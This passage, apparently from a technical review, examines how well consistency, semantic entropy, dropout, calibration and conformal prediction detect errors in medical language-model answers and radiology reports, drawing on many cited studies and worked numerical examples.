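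Three specialists then checked 105 of the questions. Based on their judgments, the AUROC rose to 0.97 for semantic entropy and fell to 0.57 for perplexity. Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that the automatic marking had understated how well semantic entropy performed.

The detailed results make the figure of 0.97 hard to accept as it stands. When all ten answers formed one group, the specialists judged the group's meaning correct in 90% of cases but the lowest-perplexity answer correct in only 57%, even though that answer belonged to the group. These percentages fit 19 and 12 of 21 questions, so the two judgments conflict on at least seven questions. When the answers formed two groups, the lowest-perplexity answer did better, with 37% judged correct compared with 11% for the largest group. Grouping errors may partly explain these conflicts. The specialists considered the grouping successful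 only if each group had a single meaning that no other group shared, and just 30% of the questions met that standard.

The result of 0.76 comes from far more questions and is probably the better guide. It also shows that agreement can work on free text. Eryılmaz and colleagues likewise found that comparing free-text answers by entailment gave an AUROC of 0.692, almost the same as the 0.686 from simple rules. Free text helps in one respect, because wrong answers can differ in more ways, whereas two random wrong answers to a question with four options will match a third of the time.

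Answer length matters more than format, at least within the women's health questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for answers under 15 characters and 0.73 for answers over 60, although the first figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1).

### Diagnosis, treatment and procedures

Savage and colleagues had earlier found a difference between types of clinical question. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B to name a diagnosis or choose a treatment in free text, and collected 15 answers per question at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. The cases came from licensing exams, published case reports and a set written at Stanford. Two physicians marked the answers to each question, and a third was added if they disagreed.

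Agreement generally predicted correct answers better than token probability or stated confidence did. The best version averaged the similarity of sentence embeddings and had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79. Its calibration was poor because nearly all the similarities fell between 0.8 and 1. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers gave a slightly lower AUROC, 0.66 to 0.74, but much better calibration.

Nearly every score separated correct from incorrect answers better for diagnosis than for treatment. With GPT-4, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment. Llama 3 was an exception, at 0.68 and 0.75. Treatment questions often have several acceptable answers but only one preferred answer, as in the earlier example of three drugs for high blood pressure. A model may then switch between reasonable treatments, some of which an examiner marks wrong.

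Testoni and Calixto extended the comparison to six types of question. Definitions were the easiest, perhaps because they resemble the encyclopaedia entries in the training data. Questions about procedures and operations were hard for every model. On the harder types, the models made more errors, and their uncertainty scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained on biomedical text, had the highest accuracy on procedures (72%) but the worst discrimination and calibration, so its uncertainty scores would give a hospital the least help in finding its remaining errors.

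Results also differed by specialty, but part of that difference may come from the questions. All ten models scored between 27% and 35% on speech and language pathology, where guessing would score 25%, while several of them scored around 90% on clinical psychology. Either speech and language pathology is exceptionally difficult for language models or some of the answer key is wrong, and no confidence score can predict errors in an answer key.

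### Small models with good AUROCs

Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of Testoni and Calixto's ten models, had the best AUROC, significantly better than that of the second-best model, which had ten times as many parameters. This is probably because larger models, as noted earlier, make fewer errors but repeat more of those that remain. However, Llama-3.2-3B's calibration was among the worst, and it answered only about half the questions in obstetrics and gynaecology correctly.

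That does not make the small model safer. Suppose it answers 51% of questions correctly, and is consistent on 80% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. Consistency would then have an AUROC of 0.75, and 74% of the consistent answers would be right. Llama-3.1-70B got 83% of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions right, so a doctor who accepted all of its answers would be right more often than one who accepted only the small model's consistent answers.

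A more accurate model can be less well calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 89% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 85%, but the Llama model's confidence matched its accuracy better.

### Why consistency is a poor way to choose between models

A given model is usually more likely to be correct on questions it answers consistently than on questions it answers inconsistently. However, the evidence doesn't support treating the most consistent model as the most reliable.

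*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions of the kind patients ask, half from MedQuAD and half from MedicationQA. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.2. The similarity score was BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a reference.

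| Model | MedQuAD, similarity | MedQuAD, judge's score | MedicationQA, similarity | MedicationQA, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.937 | 0.57 | 0.939 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.959 | 0.58 | 0.965 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.958 | 0.46 | 0.965 | 0.68 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.947 | 0.45 | 0.952 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.958 | 0.73 | 0.959 | 0.76 |

On MedQuAD, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4.1-nano had the same similarity, 0.958, but the judge scored them 0.46 and 0.73. All the similarities are high partly because BERTScore rarely gives low scores. The models' answers had a BERTScore of about 0.85 even with the human-written reference answers, though many did not match them in content.

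Most of the variation between runs was harmless rewording. Gemma 3 4B explained afibrinogenaemia, a rare bleeding disorder, in ten different ways, but the answers had an average similarity of 0.98 and the judge gave them a score of 0.95. MedGemma, however, attributed an inherited bone disease to the wrong gene, and its average score of zero on that question implies that all ten answers failed.

The five answers in the Alzheimer's example had a mean similarity of 0.95, which looks ordinary for this kind of question and not a sign of unusual confidence. MedQuAD also comes from US National Institutes of Health websites, and models of quite different quality all averaged 0.94 to 0.96 on it without dropout. The similarity functions may differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

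Buskila doesn't report whether similarity was lower for questions that a model got wrong, so the study can't give an AUROC. The judge is also imperfect, with a reliability of 0.69, where 1 is perfect, when it marked the same MedicationQA answers repeatedly. When asked whether alprazolam, a sedative, can lower blood pressure, GPT-4.1-nano replied that doctors don't normally use it for that purpose. The judge gave this cautious answer 0.04 because the reference answer, based on one group of emergency patients, was more positive.

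*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer mismatch between consistency and accuracy. It compared small models across reworded prompts, and Gemma 2 was the most consistent but the least accurate, with 33% to 43.5% of its answers correct. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* specifies that the link it reports between consistency and medical mistakes holds between models, not within a single model.

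A model's consistent answers can be more likely to be correct than its inconsistent ones, even when more consistent models are less accurate overall. For example, one model might give consistent answers to 90% of questions and be right on 45% of those and 20% of the rest. Another might be consistent on 60% and right on 90% of those and 60% of the rest. The first model would be right on 42.5% of all questions and the second on 78%.

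### Checking the explanation as well as the answer

Before most of this work, Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) found in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* that the common uncertainty scores barely worked on medical questions. They tested two sizes of Llama 2 on PubMedQA, MedQA and MedMCQA. For the scores that need several answers, they generated five per question at a temperature of 0.5.

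They proposed an alternative, two-phase verification, which looks for inconsistency in the model's explanation:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer step by step.
2. For each step, it writes a question that tests the factual claim. If a step states that a certain abnormal blood cell is typical of iron overload, the question might be which condition that cell indicates.
3. The model answers this question without seeing the explanation.
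4. It answers the same question again with the step in view.
5. An entailment model checks whether the two answers mean the same.

The uncertainty score is the number of inconsistent steps divided by the total, so two inconsistent steps out of five give a score of 0.4. An earlier method, chain-of-verification, compares the independent answer directly with the explanation. Wu and colleagues instead had the model answer twice, because two replies to the same question are easier to compare than a reply and a statement that may differ in scope.

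Averaged over the three sets of questions, the AUROCs were:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between five answers | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Token entropy, adjusted for length | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Chain-of-verification | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Two-phase verification | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Two-phase verification had the best overall average, 0.59, but chain-of-verification was close at 0.57. Two-phase verification also depends on the model's knowledge. If the model has learned the wrong meaning of an abnormal blood cell, it may give the same wrong answer with and without the explanation.

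The weak results may be due as much to Llama 2 as to the methods. The smaller model got only 30% of the MedQA questions right, not far above guessing. Correct guesses are no more consistent than wrong ones, so hardly any score could have distinguished them. *MARS* (2024) also found lower AUROCs on 415 medical questions than on general ones, using a medical version of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The paper suggests that medical answers are harder to score because they are several sentences long.

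Agreement predicts correct answers better in newer models of similar size. For Llama 2 7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 on MedQA and 0.47 on MedMCQA. For Qwen3-8B, the entropy of the model's answers had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.64 on the same sets, although Wang's system could also search for evidence. The early conclusion that agreement is almost useless in medicine no longer holds, at least for exam questions.

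Wang and colleagues used the explanations to look for errors among unanimous answers. They reasoned that the explanations should cite the same mechanism if the answer reflected medical knowledge, so they extracted the concluding claim from each of the eight explanations and measured how far the claims implied each other. This measure detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.59 on MedQA.

Challenging the model with outside evidence worked somewhat better. A program searched for documents that supported other answers, and the model then answered eight more times with these documents in view. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the unanimous answer had been wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. Telling the model to argue the opposite case, without documents, changed no majority answers on MedQA.

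In a version with neutral instructions, the model changed about 12 of its 100 wrong answers on MedQA (12%) and about 23 of its 646 right ones (3.6%). A changed answer would be a useful warning, since about a third of the changed answers had been wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers. But the test would still have missed 88 of the 100 errors.

Agreement on an answer also reveals little about the reasons behind it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six models on clinical decisions and found that more consistent answers tended to come with explanations that scored lower for faithfulness (a rank correlation of −0.47). MiniMax and MedGemma gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only 9% of the clinical concepts they cited. These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

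### What carries over to dropout

None of these experiments on generated answers used Monte Carlo dropout, which Savage and colleagues considered impractical for models of this size. Most studies, including theirs, varied the answers by sampling words, and a few varied the prompts instead. The AUROCs therefore aren't evidence that a dropout-based system detects errors, because an answer might be stable under sampling but not under dropout, or the reverse.

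Recent medical studies that did use dropout tested classifiers for sounds and images, and their results conflict. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) applied dropout to a network that detects eight findings on chest X-rays, trained on 137,593 images. Dropout flagged predictions that were confident but prone to error, and the uncertainty tracked how well the network generalised as the amount of training data changed.

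*SECURE-AI* (2026), by contrast, found higher uncertainty for right predictions than for wrong ones in a network that classifies recordings of coughs. Over 20 dropout passes, the predictive entropy averaged 0.571 for right predictions and 0.451 for wrong ones. Keeping only the half of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty reduced accuracy by 17.8 percentage points on one dataset. For certain recordings, the passes agreed confidently on a wrong answer, usually a false alarm. Dropout may not have caused the problem, since the average over the passes was very close to the prediction without dropout, and the entropy of that prediction was probably misleading too.

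Dropout in one network thus also failed to reveal reproducible errors, the same weakness that Eryılmaz and colleagues found in sampled answers. We still don't know whether dropout would expose any of the errors that a medical language model repeats under sampling. Finding out would require the comparison described earlier, with dropout on and off, on medical questions whose answers have been marked right or wrong.

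## Evidence from radiology and longer clinical texts

A radiology report contains many separate statements, so a single similarity score for the whole text can hide a disagreement about one of them, even if the similarity function is perfect.

Suppose a model writes five ten-sentence reports on the same chest X-ray. The reports are identical except for one sentence, which is "no pneumothorax" in four of them and "small pneumothorax" in the fifth. (A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse.) An ideal function gives 1 to sentences that agree and 0 to sentences that contradict each other, and the score for two reports is the average over their ten sentences. On a second X-ray, the five reports agree about every finding but word each sentence a little differently, so every pair of matching sentences scores 0.95.

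| Mean pairwise similarity | One finding in dispute | Every sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax sentence | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Each of the other nine | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Whole report | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The first set gets a slightly higher whole-report consistency score, although only that set contains a disagreement that could change the patient's treatment. In a report of twenty sentences, the same disagreement would lower the score only to 0.98. With the embeddings described earlier, which give high scores to opposite findings, it would barely lower the score.

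### Counting support for each sentence

Scoring each sentence separately avoids this averaging, but one sentence can still contain several claims. *ReXTrust* (2024) splits "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" into three claims, one for each condition. If the three were scored together, a change in one could go unnoticed because the other two stayed the same.

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) uses temperature sampling to check a report sentence by sentence. The model writes one report at a low temperature and several more at a higher one. GPT-4 then counts how many of the extra reports support each sentence of the first, and RadFlag flags sentences with too little support.

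The criteria for support follow the conventions of radiology. Radiologists often leave normal findings unstated, so a report that doesn't mention a pneumothorax still supports "no pneumothorax", but it doesn't support "small pneumothorax", because a radiologist who saw one would have reported it. GPT-4 also counts partial matches as support, such as "mild" and "moderate" enlargement of the heart. This prevents many false alarms but could hide a disagreement about whether a pneumothorax is small or large.

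The method flagged 28% of the false sentences in 208 reports by a model called MedVersa, and 73% of the sentences it flagged were false. Zhang and colleagues also flagged whole reports that contained several flagged sentences. The 57 flagged reports averaged 4.2 false statements each. The other 151 reports averaged 1.9, but together they contained more than half of all the false statements.

The method worked well for sentences about medical devices and bones. For sentences about the lungs, the heart and the pleura (the lining around the lungs, where a pneumothorax occurs), it flagged about as many true sentences as false ones. GPT-4 also labelled sentences as true or false by comparing them with a radiologist's report, and its labels matched those of clinicians on 84% of a sample of 547 sentences. Some of the method's apparent successes and failures may therefore be due to labelling errors.

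### Clinical measures of agreement

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, replaced general text similarity with measures designed for radiology. They compared an original report r with T further reports r₁…r_T, sampled at a temperature of 1:

U = (1/T) Σₜ [1 − F(r, rₜ)]

F is GREEN, a score from a language model that matches the findings in two reports and counts the errors. With ten samples, comparing each one only with the original takes ten comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of samples would take 45.

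The method for single sentences uses RadGraph, a program that extracts medical terms and labels each one as present, absent or uncertain. A sentence's uncertainty is the average share of its labelled terms that are missing from the sampled reports. "No pneumothorax" has one labelled term, "pneumothorax: absent". If two of ten sampled reports describe a pneumothorax and eight rule one out, the sentence has an uncertainty of 0.2. Unlike RadFlag, this method also counts a report that doesn't mention pneumothorax as a disagreement.

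Withholding the 20% of reports with the highest uncertainty raised the remaining reports' average GREEN score, a measure of quality, by 10% for the RaDialog model and 9.2% for a second model. These are relative gains in the score, so they don't mean that 10% more of the reports were correct.

GREEN also served as the standard of correctness here, which favours an uncertainty score built from GREEN. For RaDialog, the GREEN-based uncertainty score had a correlation of −0.53 with report quality as measured by GREEN, compared with −0.39 for a simple score based on shared wording. When RadCliQ, a different clinical measure, was used to assess the same reports, the correlations were −0.41 and −0.37. The GREEN-based score still did better, but by much less.

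In 82.9% of RaDialog's reports, the sentence with the highest uncertainty had the lowest factual precision, but the sentence with the lowest uncertainty had the highest precision in only 59.1%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to false statements that the model repeats confidently. In reports on patients with a pneumothorax, the correlation between uncertainty and quality was only −0.08. The researchers suggest that the model was trained on too few cases, since pneumothorax made up only about 1% of the positive findings in its training data.

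The sentence scores also can't detect omissions. If the original report leaves out a pneumothorax that all ten samples mention, there is no sentence to flag. The whole-report score might reveal the omission, because GREEN counts missing findings, but it would not show where the problem was.

A model that has learned to write "no pneumothorax" in almost every report may do so whatever the image shows. To get around such habits, in *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) turn each sentence into questions about the image, such as whether a lesion is present and where. The model that wrote the sentence answers them, and a program checks whether the answers fit the sentence. On 200 chest X-ray cases, the AUROC for detecting unreliable sentences was 0.676 with one question per sentence and 0.764 with five. However,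 the model may misread the image again when it answers the questions.

Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reduced the calibration error for single sentences by about 40% this way, though whole reports remained easier to calibrate. Keeping only the sentences with the highest stated confidence cut the average GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097, probably because much of the deleted text was correct.

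### Dropout in report generation

Very few studies have applied Monte Carlo dropout to generated reports. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues knew of only one study that had used any measure of uncertainty to reduce false statements in radiology reports, and it used Monte Carlo dropout. *Trust It or Not* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trained a small network with a dropout rate of 0.5 to describe chest images, then left dropout on while generating ten reports per image. It used beam search, so the differences between reports should have come from dropout and not from random word choice.

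Their similarity function pairs up the sentences of two reports, with L and L′ sentences, and adds up the similarities s of the pairs. It then applies a penalty if the reports have different numbers of sentences:

similarity = [2 / (L + L′)] × Σ s × (1 − |L − L′| / max(L, L′))

If one report has ten sentences and another omits two of them and matches the rest perfectly, their similarity is 0.71. Changing "no pneumothorax" to "small pneumothorax" leaves the number of sentences unchanged and lowers the similarity by about 0.1 at most. Omitting two normal findings, which a radiologist might do anyway, lowers the similarity far more than contradicting an important finding.

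The uncertainty score is the spread of the pairwise similarities, not their mean, so it can be zero even when every report disagrees with every other. Wang, Lin and colleagues noticed that one uncertain sentence among many certain ones has little effect on a report's score, so they also calculated a spread for each sentence. That spread can also be zero despite complete disagreement.

The study tested the whole-report score against three doctors' ratings of reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Reports on which the doctors disagreed tended to have higher uncertainty. But disagreement is not the same as error, since all three doctors can agree in rejecting a report. The study therefore doesn't establish whether dropout finds false statements.

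The chest X-ray dropout classifier from the previous section avoids the problem of comparing texts, because it scores each of eight findings separately. Combining the variation over 30 passes with the ordinary prediction raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.74 to 0.77. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* then gave the results to a language-model agent that could accept each finding or request further checks. The agent caught 63% of the classifier's errors when given the raw numbers and 79% when given a simple warning calculated from them. On the less certain half of the findings, the warning reduced the share that the agent confidently got wrong from 8.5% to 2.7%, partly because the agent requested checks on 84% of them instead of 66%.

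### Questions about medical images

Questions about an image have short answers, so a program can group the answers by meaning without splitting up a report. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) put 706 such questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1.0 and grouped its own answers. The researchers measured accuracy on a separate answer generated at a temperature of 0.1. The system left a question unanswered if the entropy across these groups exceeded a threshold.

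| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Accuracy with entropy up to 0.6 | 65.9% | 60.4% |
| Questions left unanswered | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy with entropy up to 0.3 | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Questions left unanswered | 53% | 29% |

Two of these figures differ from those in the article, which gives 62.9% for GPT-4o at the looser threshold and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at the stricter one. The article's figures appear to be errors, because its separate results for the two sets of questions yield 65.9% and 68.3%, which also match the gains it reports.

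The stricter threshold of 0.3 still allows considerable disagreement between a model's answers. Wienholt and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, so 0.3 corresponds to about 1 bit. If a model gives one answer nine times and another six times, the entropy is 0.29, which is below the threshold, so the system still answers the question.

Much of the improvement came from a change in the mix of questions. GPT-4o correctly answered 82% of the questions about what type of scan an image was, but only 14% of those about what abnormality it showed. At the stricter threshold, the system kept 114 of 125 questions about scan type and 11 of 125 about abnormalities. If accuracy within each category had stayed the same, this change in the mix would still have raised overall accuracy to about 69%. So about 18 of the 25 points gained came from removing questions from harder categories, which a hospital could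 do without asking the model each question 15 times.

Filtering out high-entropy answers did little to improve GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions about abnormalities. The model answered 12.8% of them correctly overall and 16.0% of those that passed the looser entropy threshold, but only 9.7% (3 of 31) of those that passed the stricter one.

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found similar overconfidence in eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They sampled 20 answers to each question and used agreement between the answers as the model's confidence. In every model, average confidence was well above accuracy. The three mid-sized models show the pattern:

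| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC of semantic entropy, closed questions | AUROC, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 94% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 81% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43% | 64% | 0.61 | 0.72 |

As with medical text, agreement between responses was more informative when wrong answers could differ from each other. Closed questions limit this because they have a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, was right 65% of the time but had an average confidence of 95%.

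Platt scaling, which fits a curve from confidence to observed accuracy, greatly reduced the calibration error. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open questions, one version of the error fell from 0.40 to 0.10. The AUROC stayed at 0.64 because Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the answers by confidence, so wrong answers that had ranked above right ones still did.

Byun and colleagues therefore added a second signal. A model may give the same answer every time because it relies on what such questions usually lead to and largely ignores the image. To detect this, a program samples ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy, and calculates a score h for how poorly the image supports the answer. The corrected confidence is

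σ(a·c + b·h + d)

where c is the original confidence, σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a, b and d come from questions with known answers. This raised the AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B on open questions from 0.64 to 0.75. Across all eight models and both kinds of question, the average gain was about 0.05.

### Summaries and notes

Hardly any published studies seem to examine whether agreement between repeated discharge summaries predicts errors. Research on clinical summaries mostly uses "consistency" to mean agreement with the source text. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes two ways to test this. One generates questions from the summary or the source and compares the answers, and the other uses an entailment model to check whether the source implies each sentence of the summary.

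*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) tested automatic detection of unsupported passages in 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models. One generated summary told a patient to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day. Generating the summary again would test whether the model repeats that instruction, but the hospital record can show whether a doctor ordered it. *AgenticSum* (2026) also has a language model score each summary against the clinical note. When the source is available, this tests whether it supports the summary more directly than comparing repeated summaries does, though the checking model can make mistakes too.

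Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, gave ChatGPT-5.5 the clinical notes of 80 knee-replacement patients and ran 24 of the cases three times. They used the public web interface, which doesn't show the temperature setting. The first task was to decide whether each of 17 features, such as kidney disease or a previous knee operation, was present in the notes.

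The three runs had almost the same overall scores, with F1 values of 0.893, 0.896 and 0.904, but 24 of the 408 individual classifications (5.9%) changed between runs. Each feature was either present or absent, so at least one run must have been wrong on each of those 24.

The published figures also allow an estimate of how many errors repetition missed. Each run made about 20 errors, of which 6 to 10 (roughly a third to a half) must have occurred in all three runs. Agreement was still informative, since about 2% of the classifications that stayed the same were wrong, compared with 5% of all classifications in a single run.

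The second task was to write a checklist of cost-related matters for the doctor to discuss with the patient. Experts had listed 180 essential items for the 24 cases. The three runs covered 149, 151 and 150 of them (82.8% to 83.9%), but only 126 (70%) appeared in every run. Another 45 appeared in one or two runs, and 9 never appeared. This inconsistency is not visible from the coverage rates alone.

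Ma, Xue and colleagues also looked for statements that could mislead a doctor or patient, such as a suggestion that the patient should choose a cheaper implant. They found such statements in three or four cases per run, but in three of the 24 cases the checklist was classified as having a safety problem in one run and not in another.

### Estimating uncertainty for each claim without repetition

Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *Gaokerena*, stopped using repeated answers to estimate uncertainty in their Persian medical models after asking three models the same 168 exam questions five times each. MedGemma chose the same option all five times on every question, but only 37.5% of its answers were right. Gaokerena-V, one of their own models, was right slightly more often (38.7%) but completely consistent on only 10 questions. The general model they trained further to make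 Gaokerena-V was consistent on 44, so the medical training improved accuracy but reduced consistency.

Their alternative is an uncertainty head, a small extra network that estimates whether each factual claim in an answer is false. Its inputs are the language model's attention patterns in every layer and the four highest token probabilities at each position, taken as the model processes the answer. It needs only one run, with neither dropout nor random word choice.

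Two Gaokerena models each answered 1,600 medical questions to provide training data for the heads. A program split the answers into more than 50,000 claims per model, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled each claim true or false. It labeled about 18% false. On 50 held-out answers per model, the two heads detected false claims with AUROCs of 0.785 and 0.781. The head for Gaokerena-V flagged 58% of the false claims, and 45% of the claims it flagged were false. The other head flagged 81% of the false claims, but only 30% of the claims it flagged were false. Since the AUROCs are almost equal, this difference mainly reflects the threshold at which each head flags a claim.

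Ghassabi and colleagues warn that claims from the same answer are related, so the test's 1,951 and 1,687 claims provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims would. Only DeepSeek judged whether the claims were true, so if it wrongly accepts a false dose, the head learns to accept similar claims. Ghassabi and colleagues don't report how well repeated sampling would have detected the same false claims, so it isn't clear whether the head is more accurate than repeated sampling or only faster. Like dropout, such a head wouldn't work with a closed model.

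## Using a consistency score to decide which answers a clinician checks

A hospital could use a consistency score to decide which of a model's answers a clinician checks and which go out unchecked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a threshold on the score flags 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 70 | 270 | 340 |
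| Passed | 30 | 630 | 660 |

The clinician reads 340 answers and finds about one error for every five read, while 4.5% of the passed answers are still wrong. Reading 340 answers at random would have found about 34 errors, so using the score roughly doubles the number found. A score that only divided answers into those to check and those to pass, with these results, would have an AUROC of 0.70, which is within the range of the published medical results.

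If only 2% of the answers are wrong, the same threshold flags 14 of the 20 errors and 294 correct answers. Only 6 of the 692 unflagged answers are wrong (0.9%), but the clinician still reads 308 answers, or 22 for each error found.

A stricter threshold would catch some of the remaining errors. But an error that the model repeats every time gets the highest possible consistency score, so the hospital would have to check nearly every answer to find it.

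### Turning a similarity into a probability

Mean similarity depends partly on the encoder, the length of the answers and the temperature, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% chance of being right. Even when answers agree completely, their accuracy can vary with the dataset. Eight matching answers from Qwen3-8B were usually right on MedQA but usually wrong on MedXpertQA.

To recalibrate the score, a hospital needs local cases with known answers. The model answers each case several times, a program computes the similarity, and someone marks the answer that the doctor would have seen as right or wrong. Platt scaling then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

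P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Here s is the similarity, and the local cases determine a and b. If a is 20 and b is −17.5, a similarity of 0.95 becomes an 82% chance of being right, and 0.90 becomes 62%. Isotonic regression is a more flexible alternative.

The correction needed to calibrate confidence scores can differ greatly between models. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Jais, on English exam questions and a different set of Arabic questions, using option probabilities from a single run. Qwen averaged 95% confidence on the English questions but got only 56% right. Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error across both models and both sets of questions. The fitted temperatures were 8.7 for Qwen and 3.4 for Jais on the English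 questions, and 10.9 and 5.7 on the Arabic questions. A hospital that changed models but kept the old correction would get misleading probabilities.

Lowering the sampling temperature causes a similar problem, because a similarity of 0.95 then becomes weaker evidence than before.

A new patient group can make the mapping inaccurate even if the score separates right from wrong answers as well as before. Suppose the hospital starts using the model for rarer diseases, and 300 of its next 1,000 answers are wrong. If the threshold still flags 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, 90 of the 580 unflagged answers will be wrong, or 15.5%, compared with 4.5% for the original patients.

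In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold to limit errors among accepted answers to science and general-knowledge questions. After the mix of questions changed, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Changing the prompt also required recalibration. For image models, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibrated scores could be worse than the original ones under severe changes in the data.

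A mapping from agreement between answers to a probability doesn't always fail when the questions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes one such mapping. When the mathematics problems used for calibration and testing were in different languages, the mapping's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But a hospital can't tell whether its own mapping is still accurate after a change without marking the answers to some new cases.

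Recalibration also can't make an uninformative score useful. After temperature scaling, Jais had a calibration error of only 0.042 on the Arabic questions. In one test split, 98% of its confidence values fell into two narrow groups, averaging 27% and 33%. The confidence values about matched its accuracy on average, but they hardly helped identify the errors (AUROC 0.58).

### What conformal prediction guarantees

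Conformal prediction adds a guarantee that works with any model and any score. In its basic form, it replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees that a chosen share of these sets, such as 90%, contain the right one. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure is:

1. Collect n questions with known answers.
2. For each one, compute 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct option.
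3. Sort these values and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new question, include every option for which 1 − p is at most q.

With 99 questions, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. In the earlier example, the model gave pneumonia a probability of 0.64, embolism 0.20, pleurisy 0.14 and fracture 0.02, so the set would contain pneumonia and embolism.

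The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning the new questions must be like a further random draw from the source of the calibration questions. It also requires enough calibration questions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) sets the threshold to infinity when the position in step 3 exceeds n, so every option enters the set. This happens with fewer than 9 calibration questions for a 90% guarantee and fewer than 99 for a 99% guarantee.

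The share of repeated answers that choose an option could replace p. Consistent errors would then make the sets larger. If none of the ten answers is right on well over 10% of the calibration questions, q becomes 1 and every set contains every option.

Mariya tested the method in 24 combinations of model, questions, type of probability and target. The share of sets containing the right answer was always within 0.6 percentage points of the target, but many sets were too large to be useful. For a target of 90%, after temperature scaling, the results were:

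| Model and questions | Accuracy | Average share of options in the set | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 67% |

A program that ignored the model and chose 90% of the options at random would meet the same target.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions. When Qwen's set contained a single option, that option was right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic, below the 90% target. On Arabic surgery questions, only 78% of the sets contained the right answer. A doctor who acted only on single-option sets, or who worked only in surgery, would therefore have sets that contain the right answer less than 90% of the time.

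In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to MedQA and to AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Larger prediction sets generally went with lower accuracy. But removing details that a model needed to find the answer enlarged the sets much less than adding an option to abstain did. Set size may therefore not warn a doctor that a patient's history is incomplete.

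### Guarantees for free text

Free text has no fixed list of options, so *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) instead guarantees a limit on the average share of wrong answers among those passed without review. This is closer to what a hospital needs, because a guarantee about all answers may not hold for the ones that skip review.

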